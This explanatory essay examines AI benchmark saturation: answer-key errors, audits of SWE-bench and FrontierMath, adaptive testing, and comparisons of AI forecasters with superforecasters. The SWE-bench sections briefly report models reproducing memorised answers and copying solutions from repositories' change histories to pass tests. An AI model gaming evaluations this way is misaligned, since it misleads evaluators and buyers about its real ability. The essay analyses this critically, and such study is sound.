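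Akhtar and colleagues use the square root to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results, but this choice has a large effect on the index. With the usual standard error, based on all 500 problems, the gap is 1.4 standard errors and the index falls to 0.14. That counts as low saturation, which would be a misleading label because a gap of 1.4 standard errors is still too small to rule out chance. On Humanity's Last Exam, first and fifth place were 11.4 points apart, which is nearly nine standard errors by the usual method but only 1.2 by the square-root method. LiveBench, whose leading models all scored about 79%, is highly saturated by either method, with an index of 0.99 using the square root and 0.70 using the usual standard error.

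When Akhtar and colleagues replaced $\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ throughout, the benchmarks stayed in roughly the same order, but only 18.3% stayed in the same category. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated. On the index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated (54.5% of those more than five years old, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old), but the difference could be due to chance. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula uses the standard error, which is smaller when a test has more items. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions.

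Akhtar and colleagues use "saturation" only when the top models' scores are both close together and near the highest score the benchmark allows. They call it "stagnation" when the scores bunch together further below that maximum, and better models may end it. The index doesn't distinguish between the two because it treats the best score so far as the limit. LiveBench's top models may have shared a weakness that later models lack.

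### What a point is worth near 100%

A rise from 98% to 99% halves the number of failures, while a rise from 50% to 60% cuts them by only a fifth, despite being ten times as large in percentage points. In logits (log-odds), the first rise is 0.70 and the second is 0.41. A chart of percentages therefore flattens as models approach 100%, even if their ability is growing as fast as before.

Scores near 100% are also less precise than they look. With 500 items, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points at a score of 50% and only 0.6 at 98%. In logits, it is

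$$SE_{\text{logit}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{np(1-p)}}$$

which gives 0.09 at 50% and 0.32 at 98%. A score of 98% rests on just ten failures, and ten is a small number from which to estimate a rate. The 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 1% to 3.6%, so the model might fail on one similar task in 100 or one in 27. To be as precise in logits at 98% as 500 items are at 50%, a benchmark would need about 6,400 items.

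The ordinary formula for the standard error breaks down for a perfect score because it gives zero. A model that fails on 0.6% of tasks has a 5% chance of solving all 500 items. A score of 500 out of 500 is therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below about 0.6%, but not that it is zero.

### Why scores predict less among the leaders

A benchmark that predicts outcomes well across all models may predict them badly among the best ones. Suppose that, over a wide range of models, scores on a coding benchmark have a correlation of 0.8 with the share of fixes that reviewers accept. A buyer considers only the leading models, whose scores vary 30% as much. If the relation is a straight line, with the same scatter around it everywhere, the correlation among the leaders is

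$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2 + 0.8^2 \times 0.3^2}} \approx 0.37$$

The line is as steep as before, but the differences in score are now small compared with everything else that affects acceptance. If scores and acceptance rates are roughly normally distributed, the model with the higher score also has the higher acceptance rate in about 80% of random pairs drawn from the full range, and in about 62% of pairs drawn from the top models. Chance alone would give 50%. A weak correlation among top models therefore doesn't prove that a benchmark has stopped measuring anything useful.

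### Wrong answer keys

Faulty items have little effect on a weak model's score, but they can account for most of a strong model's failures. If 3% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, and correct answers to those items count as failures, a model that answers every item correctly will score 97%.

| Share of items the solver gets right | Score | Share of recorded failures that were correct answers |
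|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48.5% | 3% |
| 90% | 87.3% | 21% |
| 99% | 96.0% | 75% |
| 100% | 97.0% | 100% |

Because of mistakes in the answer key, a perfect solver would score 97%, and a solver who is right 99% of the time scores 96%. Someone who studies the second solver's answers marked wrong to find its weaknesses will mostly find mistakes in the key.

A score of 99% on this benchmark would be suspicious. To get it, a solver would have to give the key's wrong answer on at least two-thirds of the faulty items. It might match a few by luck or by making the same mistake as the person who wrote the key, but if it matches many, it has probably seen the answers.

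Something similar seems to have happened on SWE-bench Verified, where the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines the remaining failures. OpenAI selected the 138 of the 500 issues that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six software engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the 138 issues. Most of the faulty tests require details that the description doesn't mention. For one issue, the tests require a function named `get_annotation`, so a working fix that uses another name fails.

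The 59.4% applies only to the issues that OpenAI audited, which it chose because o3 often failed them. The faulty issues number 82, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If nobody could fairly solve any of them, the ceiling would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score. The true ceiling is uncertain, because OpenAI describes the faulty issues as "extremely difficult or impossible" and did not audit the other 362.

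METR's maintainers, by contrast, rarely found a valid fix among those that had failed the tests. Both results can be true because a faulty test lowers a model's score only if the model's fix is otherwise good, and most of the failed fixes the maintainers saw were not. OpenAI's audit also looked at problems that models often failed, so it would find tests that reject good fixes but few that accept bad ones, although METR found that tests commonly accept bad fixes.

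OpenAI also found signs of memorised answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 issues that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those issues are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the whole field had gained in six months. In one case the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning shows that it had memorised the setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each issue, for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced some of the original fixes or descriptions word for word. They had evidently been trained on some of the answers, though this doesn't show how many points they gained as a result.

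OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in the eight months before OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. An automated review, checked by a researcher, flagged 200 tasks as broken, and engineers in a separate review judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

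Some of the broken tasks don't lower scores, because their tests check too little. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the automated review did so in 4.1%. The other broken tasks, 23–25% of the benchmark, tend to reject correct work. That would put the ceiling at 75–77%, below the best model's score of 80.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Such copying may explain the score above the ceiling.

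But a strict test doesn't reject every correct fix, and auditors disagree about which tasks are unsolvable. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, by a programmer who checked the whole set, estimates that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable, which implies a ceiling of 76–85%. The score of 80.3% is above the ceiling by some estimates and below it by others. That is a good reason to inspect the successful runs for copying, but it doesn't prove that any occurred.

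### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a benchmark of original mathematics problems, most of which would take a specialist hours or days. Its hardest part, Tier 4, went from almost unsolved to saturated in little more than a year. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), from the Chinese technology site QbitAI. GPT-5 Pro later scored 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). QbitAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. OpenAI rounded this to 98% and announced that its model "saturates" the test.

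The last of these scores comes from a corrected set of problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems were corrected and seven were removed. If all 19 errors had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the old set.

So part of the rise from 38% to 97.6% may come from the repairs, but that part is limited. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 of 48 private problems, and 41 remain. Even if all 18 survived unchanged and the model also got credit for all 12 corrected problems, it would have scored 30 out of 41, or 73%. At least 24 points of the rise therefore reflect a difference in performance between the two models.

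OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 private Tier 4 problems, with solutions, while Epoch AI holds back the rest. A model that had memorised the solutions would do better on the shared problems. GPT-5.4 Pro did worse on them, solving 25% of the shared problems and 55% of the others, though with so few problems the difference could be chance. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% corresponds to 40 correct answers out of 41. Even if all seven of the removed problems came from the 20 that Epoch AI held back, 13 of those remain, and Astra must have solved at least 12. Memorising the shared solutions therefore can't explain the score, unless OpenAI has since gained access to more of the problems.

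Astra failed one of 41 problems, so the 95% interval for its success rate on similar problems runs from about 87% to 99.9%. A second model that solved 38 of them might be just as good.

### What a saturated score still shows

A score of 97.6% shows that the model can solve nearly all of these problems with this harness. Provided the answers weren't memorised, that is a lower bound on its ability, which is sometimes all anyone needs. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation of a valid benchmark may simply mean that models have mastered the task. A saturated benchmark can also still detect a decline. If a new version falls from 98% to 90% on 500 items, it fails 40 more of them, far too many to attribute to chance.

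A score near the top of a benchmark's scale doesn't show how much further the model's ability extends. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems on 68 conjectures that mathematicians had not settled by August 2026, with a budget of $300 per conjecture. Their summary gives a result only for GPT-6 Astra, which solved two, or 3%. Another model with the same score as Astra on FrontierMath Tier 4 might solve none of these conjectures, or ten.

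A saturated score gives no new information about work outside the benchmark. A model that passes every test could still write many fixes that maintainers would reject, and its developer couldn't use the benchmark to measure further improvement, because those fixes already pass.

### The unknown limit in forecasting

A forecasting tournament also has a best achievable score, but nobody knows what it is. Suppose that, given everything anyone could know in advance, each event has an 80% chance of happening. The best possible forecast is then 80% every time, which has an expected Brier score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16.

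When the top forecasters all score about 0.16, they may have reached the best achievable score, or they may all be missing the same information. It is hard to tell which, because we don't know the true probabilities of real events. Examining a single event can't show whether 80% was the right forecast, whereas engineers could find SWE-bench's faulty tests by examining its failures.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) gives a more general account of such limits. A task's ceiling depends on how much of the uncertainty about the right output the input can remove. Sometimes a person could supply the missing information, as when whoever filed a software issue adds the required function name. Sometimes the information has no fixed value, as with readers' tastes in poetry. In forecasting, the information doesn't exist until the event has happened.

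Majumdar's ceiling is a share of the uncertainty, measured in bits, not a maximum score. If half of all events have an 80% chance and the other half a 20% chance, a perfect forecaster picks the likelier outcome correctly 80% of the time but removes only 28% of the uncertainty. Majumdar also applies Akhtar's index to different kinds of benchmark and finds that most of the writing benchmarks are saturated well below the maximum score, while the saturated mathematics benchmarks have nearly perfect top scores. This fits the theory, but inconsistent graders would produce the same pattern.

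Tournaments keep asking new questions, so forecasters can't memorise the answers, but new questions don't guarantee that scores will distinguish one forecaster from another. Suppose one forecaster gives a probability of 80% to events that have an 80% chance of happening, and another gives 75%. The second forecaster's expected Brier score is worse by 0.0025. Even if both answer the same questions, it would take nearly a thousand questions to have an even chance of detecting that difference. Forecasters close to the best achievable score are hard to tell apart for much the same reason as models close to 100% on a benchmark.

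### Remedies

Correcting the answer keys raises the ceiling and removes the reward for memorising wrong answers. It can also change scores a good deal without changing the order of the models. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports, citing Epoch AI, that the corrections raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar. Old and new scores are not comparable unless somebody reruns the older models, which Epoch AI has done for some of them.

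A common shortcut when auditing a benchmark is to check only the items that strong models fail. This takes less work, but it biases the result because it finds the errors that lower scores and misses those that raise them. A fair audit would also check a random sample of the items that models pass. Even with a correct answer key, a benchmark can't distinguish between models that solve every item. Tier 4 was saturated within about three months of its repair.

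Harder items give scores room to rise again, though often not for long. Scores on SWE-bench Pro went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Harder items can also leave scores near zero, where two successes out of 68 are as uninformative as two failures would be near the top. Astra's score on the Erdős conjectures was 2 out of 68, or 3%, with a 95% interval from less than 1% to about 10%. That test should become more precise for a while as models improve.

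An advantage of unsolved problems is that no model can have seen their solutions. The AI must submit its proof or disproof in Lean, software that checks every logical step, so grading doesn't rely on an answer key that could contain errors, although the Lean version of a conjecture could still misstate it. Nobody knows how many of the 68 problems anyone can solve, so the highest achievable score is unknown, much as it is in a forecasting tournament. Bloom, a mathematician, chose the problems from 652 for their interest and difficulty, a method that Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* calls "highly subjective".

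Adaptive testing chooses different items for different models, as some school tests do for pupils. On the logistic curve, the information that an item provides about a model's ability is

$$I = a^2\,p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the model's chance of success and $a$ is the slope, or how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. With equal slopes, an item that the model has a 50% chance of solving provides about 13 times as much information as one it has a 98% chance of solving. Most of the items on a nearly saturated benchmark are therefore a waste of computing time for the leading models.

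Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, built such a test from six existing benchmarks. They estimated each item's difficulty and slope from the results of 102 models. To test a new model, their program estimates its ability, gives it the most informative remaining item, updates the estimate and repeats. They tested successive versions of six models during training and checked how steadily the measured ability rose. With 50 items per benchmark, the rank correlation between training progress and measured ability was 0.86, compared with 0.62 for an existing method of choosing 50 items. The new method's results were also less erratic from one version to the next, and its rankings better predicted rankings on other benchmarks.

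These were fairly small models, far less capable than the strongest models of 2026. Adaptive testing has a limit with the strongest models, because if a model can answer every item, no selection method can find an informative one. Hofmann and colleagues found that many items with low slopes were mislabelled, so checking slopes is a quick way to find items that may be faulty. But if every model fails an item, the data don't show whether it is too difficult or has a wrong answer key, and somebody has to check it by hand. Adaptive testing is most useful for a large benchmark that still has sound items hard enough to distinguish the strongest models.

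The easiest change is to report failures instead of successes. "Failures fell from 2% to 1%" describes the improvement better than "the score rose from 98% to 99%", particularly for a company that has to pay for each failure. But it adds no precision. On 500 items, the change means five failures instead of ten. Even if the better model solved everything the other one did and five more, the difference could still be due to chance. When two equally good models differ on five items, there is about a 6% chance that one of them gets all five right.

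Wrong answer keys also distort failure rates more than they distort scores. If 3% of the keys are wrong and a model's true failure rate halves from 2% to 1%, its recorded rate falls only from 4.9% to 4.0%, or by about a fifth. Developers who report failure rates should therefore check the failures first and publish how many were real. Someone who knows the subject could review 10 or 20 failures in an afternoon, and a buyer would learn more from that count than from another decimal place in the score.

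## A worked case, whether AI has matched superforecasters

ForecastBench is an AI benchmark that works like a forecasting tournament. Every two weeks, the Forecasting Research Institute asks AI systems for probabilities on 500 yes-or-no questions about future events and scores their forecasts as the outcomes become known. For comparison, the institute has forecasts from 39 superforecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, states that several AI systems are "statistically indistinguishable from superforecaster-level accuracy". The institute tested each system against the assumption that it is exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for the top system, from the British startup Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's submissions, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's.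 A p-value of 0.14 means that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 14% of the time. Researchers usually call a gap real only if that figure is below 5%.

The institute cautioned that the results may shift as more questions are settled. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable with time. The systems' confidence intervals also overlap considerably with the superforecasters', which the institute takes as stronger evidence that AI has matched superforecasters than that it has surpassed them. But on the half of the questions that come from prediction markets, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast. On the other half, which a program generates from public data, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary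 leaderboard. The institute concluded that many AI systems probably outperform superforecasters on the generated questions.

### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

ForecastBench has two kinds of question. A program writes the dataset questions, such as whether a swimmer will still hold a world record on a given date, from templates and public data. The market questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, come from forecasting platforms like Polymarket and Metaculus. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill, because they often call for judgment about one-off events, while dataset questions reward looking up a lot of data. The overall score gives both kinds equal weight.

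The superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024, and today's AI systems have answered different ones, so a plain Brier score would favour whoever had the easier set. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes how ForecastBench corrects for this. For a market question, it measures difficulty by the squared error of the market price and subtracts that from the forecaster's squared error. If a forecaster says 70%, the market says 60% and the event happens, the forecaster's error is 0.09 and the market's is 0.16, so the adjusted score is −0.07. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the market.

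Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from everyone's scores at once. It fits the model

$$\text{Brier}_{ij} = a_i + d_j + \text{error}$$

where $a_i$ belongs to the forecaster and $d_j$ to the question. Two forecasters who share no questions can still be compared through others who overlap with both, much as Epoch AI's index links models through shared benchmarks. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5, the best model on the leaderboard in October 2025, had no questions in common with the superforecasters. Its standing relative to them came entirely from the models in between.

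To publish a market score as a Brier Index, the institute adds back the average difficulty of all market questions and then converts the result to the 0–100% scale. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a forum analysis of the benchmark's data as of 11 August, worked through this for the superforecasters. On the 57 of their market questions that had been settled, their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. The average difficulty of all market questions was 0.0769, which gives

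$$\left(1-\sqrt{0.0769-0.0173}\right)\times 100\% \approx 75.6\%$$

In April, the same forecasts had an index of 80.3. The index changed because the average difficulty of the whole pool of market questions rose from about 0.056 to 0.077 as new questions were settled. Someone who compared an AI's index from August with the human index from April would therefore find a gap of nearly five points that has nothing to do with forecasting. Comparing adjusted scores, or two index values from the same day, avoids this problem.

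### The score for copying a price

For each market question, the institute shows forecasters the market price, usually from ten days before the forecasts are due. Some models repeat that price as their forecast. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt, and that 26 of its 122 forecasts matched the price exactly. The superforecasters also saw prices, and some mentioned them when explaining their forecasts.

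A useful zero for the market score is therefore what someone would get by copying the price. Dominus puts this at 70.93.

| Market questions, August 2026 | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| The institute's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the day forecasts are due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
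| Cassi | 76.6 |

The models' score of 68.1 is fairly close to the superforecasters' 75.6, but they would have scored higher by repeating the price given in the prompt. Most of their improvement over a coin flip came from information in the prompt.

Dominus says a copier couldn't have scored 72.3, because nobody was shown the later price. But entrants may use any tools, and Bastani and colleagues point out that a model could look up the current price when it submits. This makes 72.3 the fairer baseline for a system with web access. Cassi scored about 4.3 points above it and the superforecasters about 3.3, so copying doesn't explain all of either score, though luck might explain some of the rest.

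A forecaster's margin over the market price matters most to someone who can already see that price. The superforecasters' advantage of 0.0173 is worth about $865 per decision when $100,000 is at stake, averaged over all possible costs of protection. If no market covers a company's question, a high score on market questions doesn't show how well a system would answer it, because the system would have no price to work from. The baseline models scored little better than a coin flip without a price, although they also had no news or tools.

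Dominus is a pseudonym, so readers have to judge the analysis by its method. The main steps match what the institute has published, including the ten-day-old prices and the use of the market's own Brier score to measure difficulty. Putting Dominus's figures into the formula reproduces the published index for both April and August, and anyone can repeat that check in a few minutes. The article's tests of individual entries are harder to verify because they depend on Dominus's own processing of 423,396 forecasts, though Dominus links to the code.

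In those tests, 442 of the 527 entries with enough settled market questions did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better once Dominus had corrected for running so many tests. The adjusted scores compare each entry with the price on the due date, which was more accurate than the price forecasters were shown by 0.0076 Brier points. Dominus's summary, that 442 forecasters did worse than the price they were shown, therefore isn't quite right. A model that copied the shown price perfectly would score 0.0076 points worse than the due-date price, and with enough questions it would count among the 442. The result does support the weaker claim that most entries would have done better by looking up the market price on the due date and submitting it.

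### What "statistically indistinguishable" leaves open

A high p-value can mean that two forecasters are equally good or that there isn't enough data to tell them apart. Dominus's intervals for the market questions show how plausible the second explanation is.

| | Adjusted score (lower is better) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 |
| Superforecasters | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 |

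Cassi leads by 0.0047. If the two scores are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from Cassi leading by about 0.029 to the superforecasters leading by about 0.020. In October 2025, GPT-4.5 trailed the superforecasters by 0.020 overall, and the institute reported that humans were still ahead. With this much uncertainty, a system that trailed the superforecasters by 0.020 on market questions would have about an even chance of being judged statistically indistinguishable from them.

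The overall comparison should be more precise, because the superforecasters have 521 settled dataset questions as well as the 57 market ones. But the dataset questions count for only half of the score, so the small number of market questions still limits its precision. A firmer claim of parity would require naming a margin in advance, such as 0.01 Brier points, and showing that the whole interval lies within it.

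With a correction for 527 tests, the best entry would need a p-value below about 0.0001 to count as beating the price on its own. Cassi's was 0.004 and the superforecasters' was 0.017. Dominus argues that these two should be judged without the correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human reference since 2024. The argument is weaker for Cassi, because the institute singled it out in July for being at the top of the leaderboard, and many of the outcomes that put it there are also in Dominus's data. The top entry among hundreds has usually had some luck, so the fair test of Cassi is how it does on questions settled since July.

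### The objections of a company that sells superforecasting

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in their staying ahead. A week after the institute's announcement, the company published a reply, *Not So Fast*. It mainly objects that the institute compared AI systems that keep improving with a single set of human forecasts from July 2024. It adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and update their forecasts.

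The complaint about teamwork is partly justified, since the Good Judgment Project's experiments found that teams did better than individuals. But the human entry on ForecastBench is the median of 39 people's forecasts, which cancels many individual errors. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* made the opposite complaint in the comments, that comparing one model with the median of a crowd is unfair to the model. Cassi's system also combines several models, so both sides benefit from averaging. Neither side can update its forecasts on market questions, because ForecastBench takes only one forecast per question.

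The age of the human forecasts is harder to dismiss. On market questions, the superforecasters' 2024 results can be compared with AI results from 2026 only through the market price, so the comparison is fair only if that price was about equally hard to beat in both years. Markets may have become more accurate since 2024, for example because AI forecasters now trade on them, in which case the comparison makes the superforecasters look too good. If markets have become less accurate, it makes the AI systems look too good. The leaderboard can't show which of these has happened.

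The two sets of questions also cover different lengths of time. Cassi's entry has 10 May 2026 in its name and first passed the superforecasters on 29 June, exactly 50 days later, which is how long a new entry has to wait. If it did start on 10 May, every question behind its August score was settled within about three months, while the superforecasters' questions had two years to be settled. A system that predicts the next few weeks well might have less of an advantage over the market at longer range.

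Good Judgment also objects to the questions. One of the institute's examples of a market question is whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster could answer from a climate database as easily as any dataset question. This weakens the institute's case for treating Cassi's lead on market questions as special, but it has less bearing on the overall claim of parity.

Its last objection is that the institute hasn't shown whether the leading systems forecast independently or only repackage market prices. As outside evidence, it describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system matched the market on US interest rate decisions and cited market-based trackers in its explanations. Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, they held their forecast of a cut at 100% while the market's was in the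 low 90s. But being right at 100% instead of 92% improves a Brier score by only 0.0064. The record is also still short, because it starts in November 2024 and the Federal Reserve makes about eight such decisions a year.

In the institute's favour, it had disclosed most of these problems itself, including GPT-4.5's copying, and had tested its difficulty adjustment. Dominus reports that in the institute's simulations, the adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with forecasters' true ability, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues at the institute also extended the trend in models' scores and estimated that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The announcement came four months before that November estimate.

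The institute promised a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026, which would remove the problem of the old baseline, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. Good Judgment expects that a round run like the last one would only produce another baseline that goes out of date. It would prefer a continuing contest with updates and questions chosen by people who have decisions to make.

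### Contests with fresh human forecasts

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a contest that avoids several of these problems. Ten of its professional forecasters and a large field of AI bots answer the same questions in the same season, and Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It picks the ten best bots using questions that the professionals didn't answer. If it picked them using the questions in the comparison, the bot team would include some that had just been lucky on those questions. Metaculus then combines the ten bots' forecasts into one team forecast and the professionals' forecasts into another.

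Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the latest season and lists the earlier ones. Negative scores mean that the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
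| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

Metaculus bases these scores on the log score. If the professionals gave 80% to the actual outcome of a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 65%, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it 79.8%.

The p-value for the summer result is 0.935, which means that if the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points 93.5% of the time. It isn't the probability that the teams are equal. The last interval in the table follows from this p-value, and at its two ends the bots would have given about 75% or 85% where the professionals gave 80%. The summer season therefore can't show which team is better, but it rules out a gap like that of mid-2025. In its July reply, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's professionals as leading every contest by a large margin, but the 2026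 results have made that point out of date.

The near tie depends somewhat on how performance is measured. According to Metaculus, the professionals scored better on 64% of the 99 shared questions in the spring, but many of the bots' wins were larger. A split that uneven would come up less than 1% of the time if each question were a coin toss. A few questions made up for the bots' more frequent losses. Ranked individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, and four did so in the summer.

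Averaging forecasts also helped only when the forecasters were good. A team of all 274 bots in the summer season scored −12.08, much worse than the ten best. At most, a small group of specialised AI systems has matched the professionals.

People and AI systems compete on the same leaderboard in the Metaculus Cup. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that other AIs came second and fifth. In the previous Cup, humans took the top two places and the startup Preseen's AI came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

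As Aldous found, first place among hundreds of entrants is weak evidence about who is best, and each Cup has only about fifty questions. Three AIs in the top five is better evidence, though how much better depends on how many AIs entered. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, likens the placings to exhibition results rather than a strict head-to-head test.

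Less specialised bots have done much less well in the Cup. In spring 2026, a bot that Metaculus built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd of 1,130 entrants, but most of those it beat had skipped at least a quarter of the questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the bot also ranked 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered more than three-quarters of them.

### Betting profits

Money won on a prediction market is an outcome outside any benchmark. To make a profit, a forecaster has to disagree with the price and be right often enough to more than cover the fees, so copying the price earns nothing. Hindustan Times reports that on the market Kalshi, the startup FutureSearch had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio, and that one of Preseen's developers had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history.

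Such reports have a selection problem, because people who lose money seldom announce it. A gambler with no skill who bets at fair odds has at most a 35/1,940,000 chance, or about 1 in 55,000, of turning $35 into $1.94 million, however he places his bets. If someone had named this developer before he started, his return would be overwhelming evidence of skill. But he is in the news because of his return, and if enough people make long-shot bets, a few will win enormous sums without any skill. Probably far fewer than 55,000 people bet with AI forecasting systems, which makes pure luck a less likely explanation. Even so, the return doesn't show how much of the skill was the AI's and how much was the developer's.

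The 6% gain could easily be luck, since it comes from one portfolio over a few months. A list of every bet, with its size and the price at the time, would allow a proper test, especially if the company had committed to the portfolio and the end date beforehand.

Profit also measures something different from the accuracy scores. FutureSearch bets only where its AI's forecast differs from the market's, whereas a ForecastBench entrant has to answer every question. A system could be less accurate than the market on average and still make money on the few questions where its forecasts are better, so the betting profits don't contradict Dominus's finding about the 442 entries.

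Sports betting provides a comparison without this freedom to choose. For the 2026 football World Cup, researchers at Trinity College Dublin scored forecasts by people and AI agents against the betting odds. Partway through the tournament, The Scientist's *AI and Humans Duel to Predict World Cup Outcomes* (2026) reported average scores of −158 for the AIs and −725 for the humans. Neither group had beaten the odds. The humans were mostly fans, so we can learn little about superforecasters from these scores.

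### How far the claim extends

By summer 2026, the best specialised AI systems were about as accurate as top human forecasters on clearly worded public questions that are settled within a few months. The evidence does not support a stronger claim. It comes mainly from the two Metaculus seasons, in which people and bots forecast the same questions at the same time. ForecastBench's results are consistent with this, but neither source shows that AI is ahead overall. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* went slightly further in November, stating that AI forecasters "equal or beat" the best humans on traditional questions. It puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised systems.

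Several kinds of question lie outside these tests:

- **Conditional questions** ask how likely one event is if another happens, such as a stock market crash if a given party wins an election. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested these about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Cassi has since said that it is confident in its conditional forecasts and already sells them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461*, but a seller's confidence is not a test result.
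- **Causal questions** ask what difference a decision would make. A bad economy might both bring a party to power and continue afterwards, so a correct conditional forecast could still mislead someone who wants to know the party's effect. Researchers can't rerun an election to check. The institute is instead using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, where they can reload a saved game and change one thing.
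- **Long-range questions** take decades to settle, and there is no long record of AI forecasts to examine. Good results over three months don't show how accuracy declines over thirty years.
- **Questions about AI progress** have gone badly for people and AI systems alike. Earlier in the summer of 2026, top forecasters of both kinds gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, that year. Astral Codex Ten counts this among a series of forecasts that were too low.
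- **Questions about quantities** ask for a range or a full set of probabilities, such as next quarter's inflation. ForecastBench had only yes-or-no questions at the time of the claim. Metaculus does include numerical ones, and its bots did better than the professionals on them in the spring, but there were only 21.
- **Private questions** depend on facts that aren't public and have no market price to start from. Good Judgment says that in its work for clients, language models haven't equalled superforecasters, though it admits that the sample is small. A company could run its own test by putting the same questions to an AI system and to its staff, recording both sets of probabilities before the outcomes are known, and comparing their Brier scores after a few dozen decisions. Only a large difference would show up in so small a sample.
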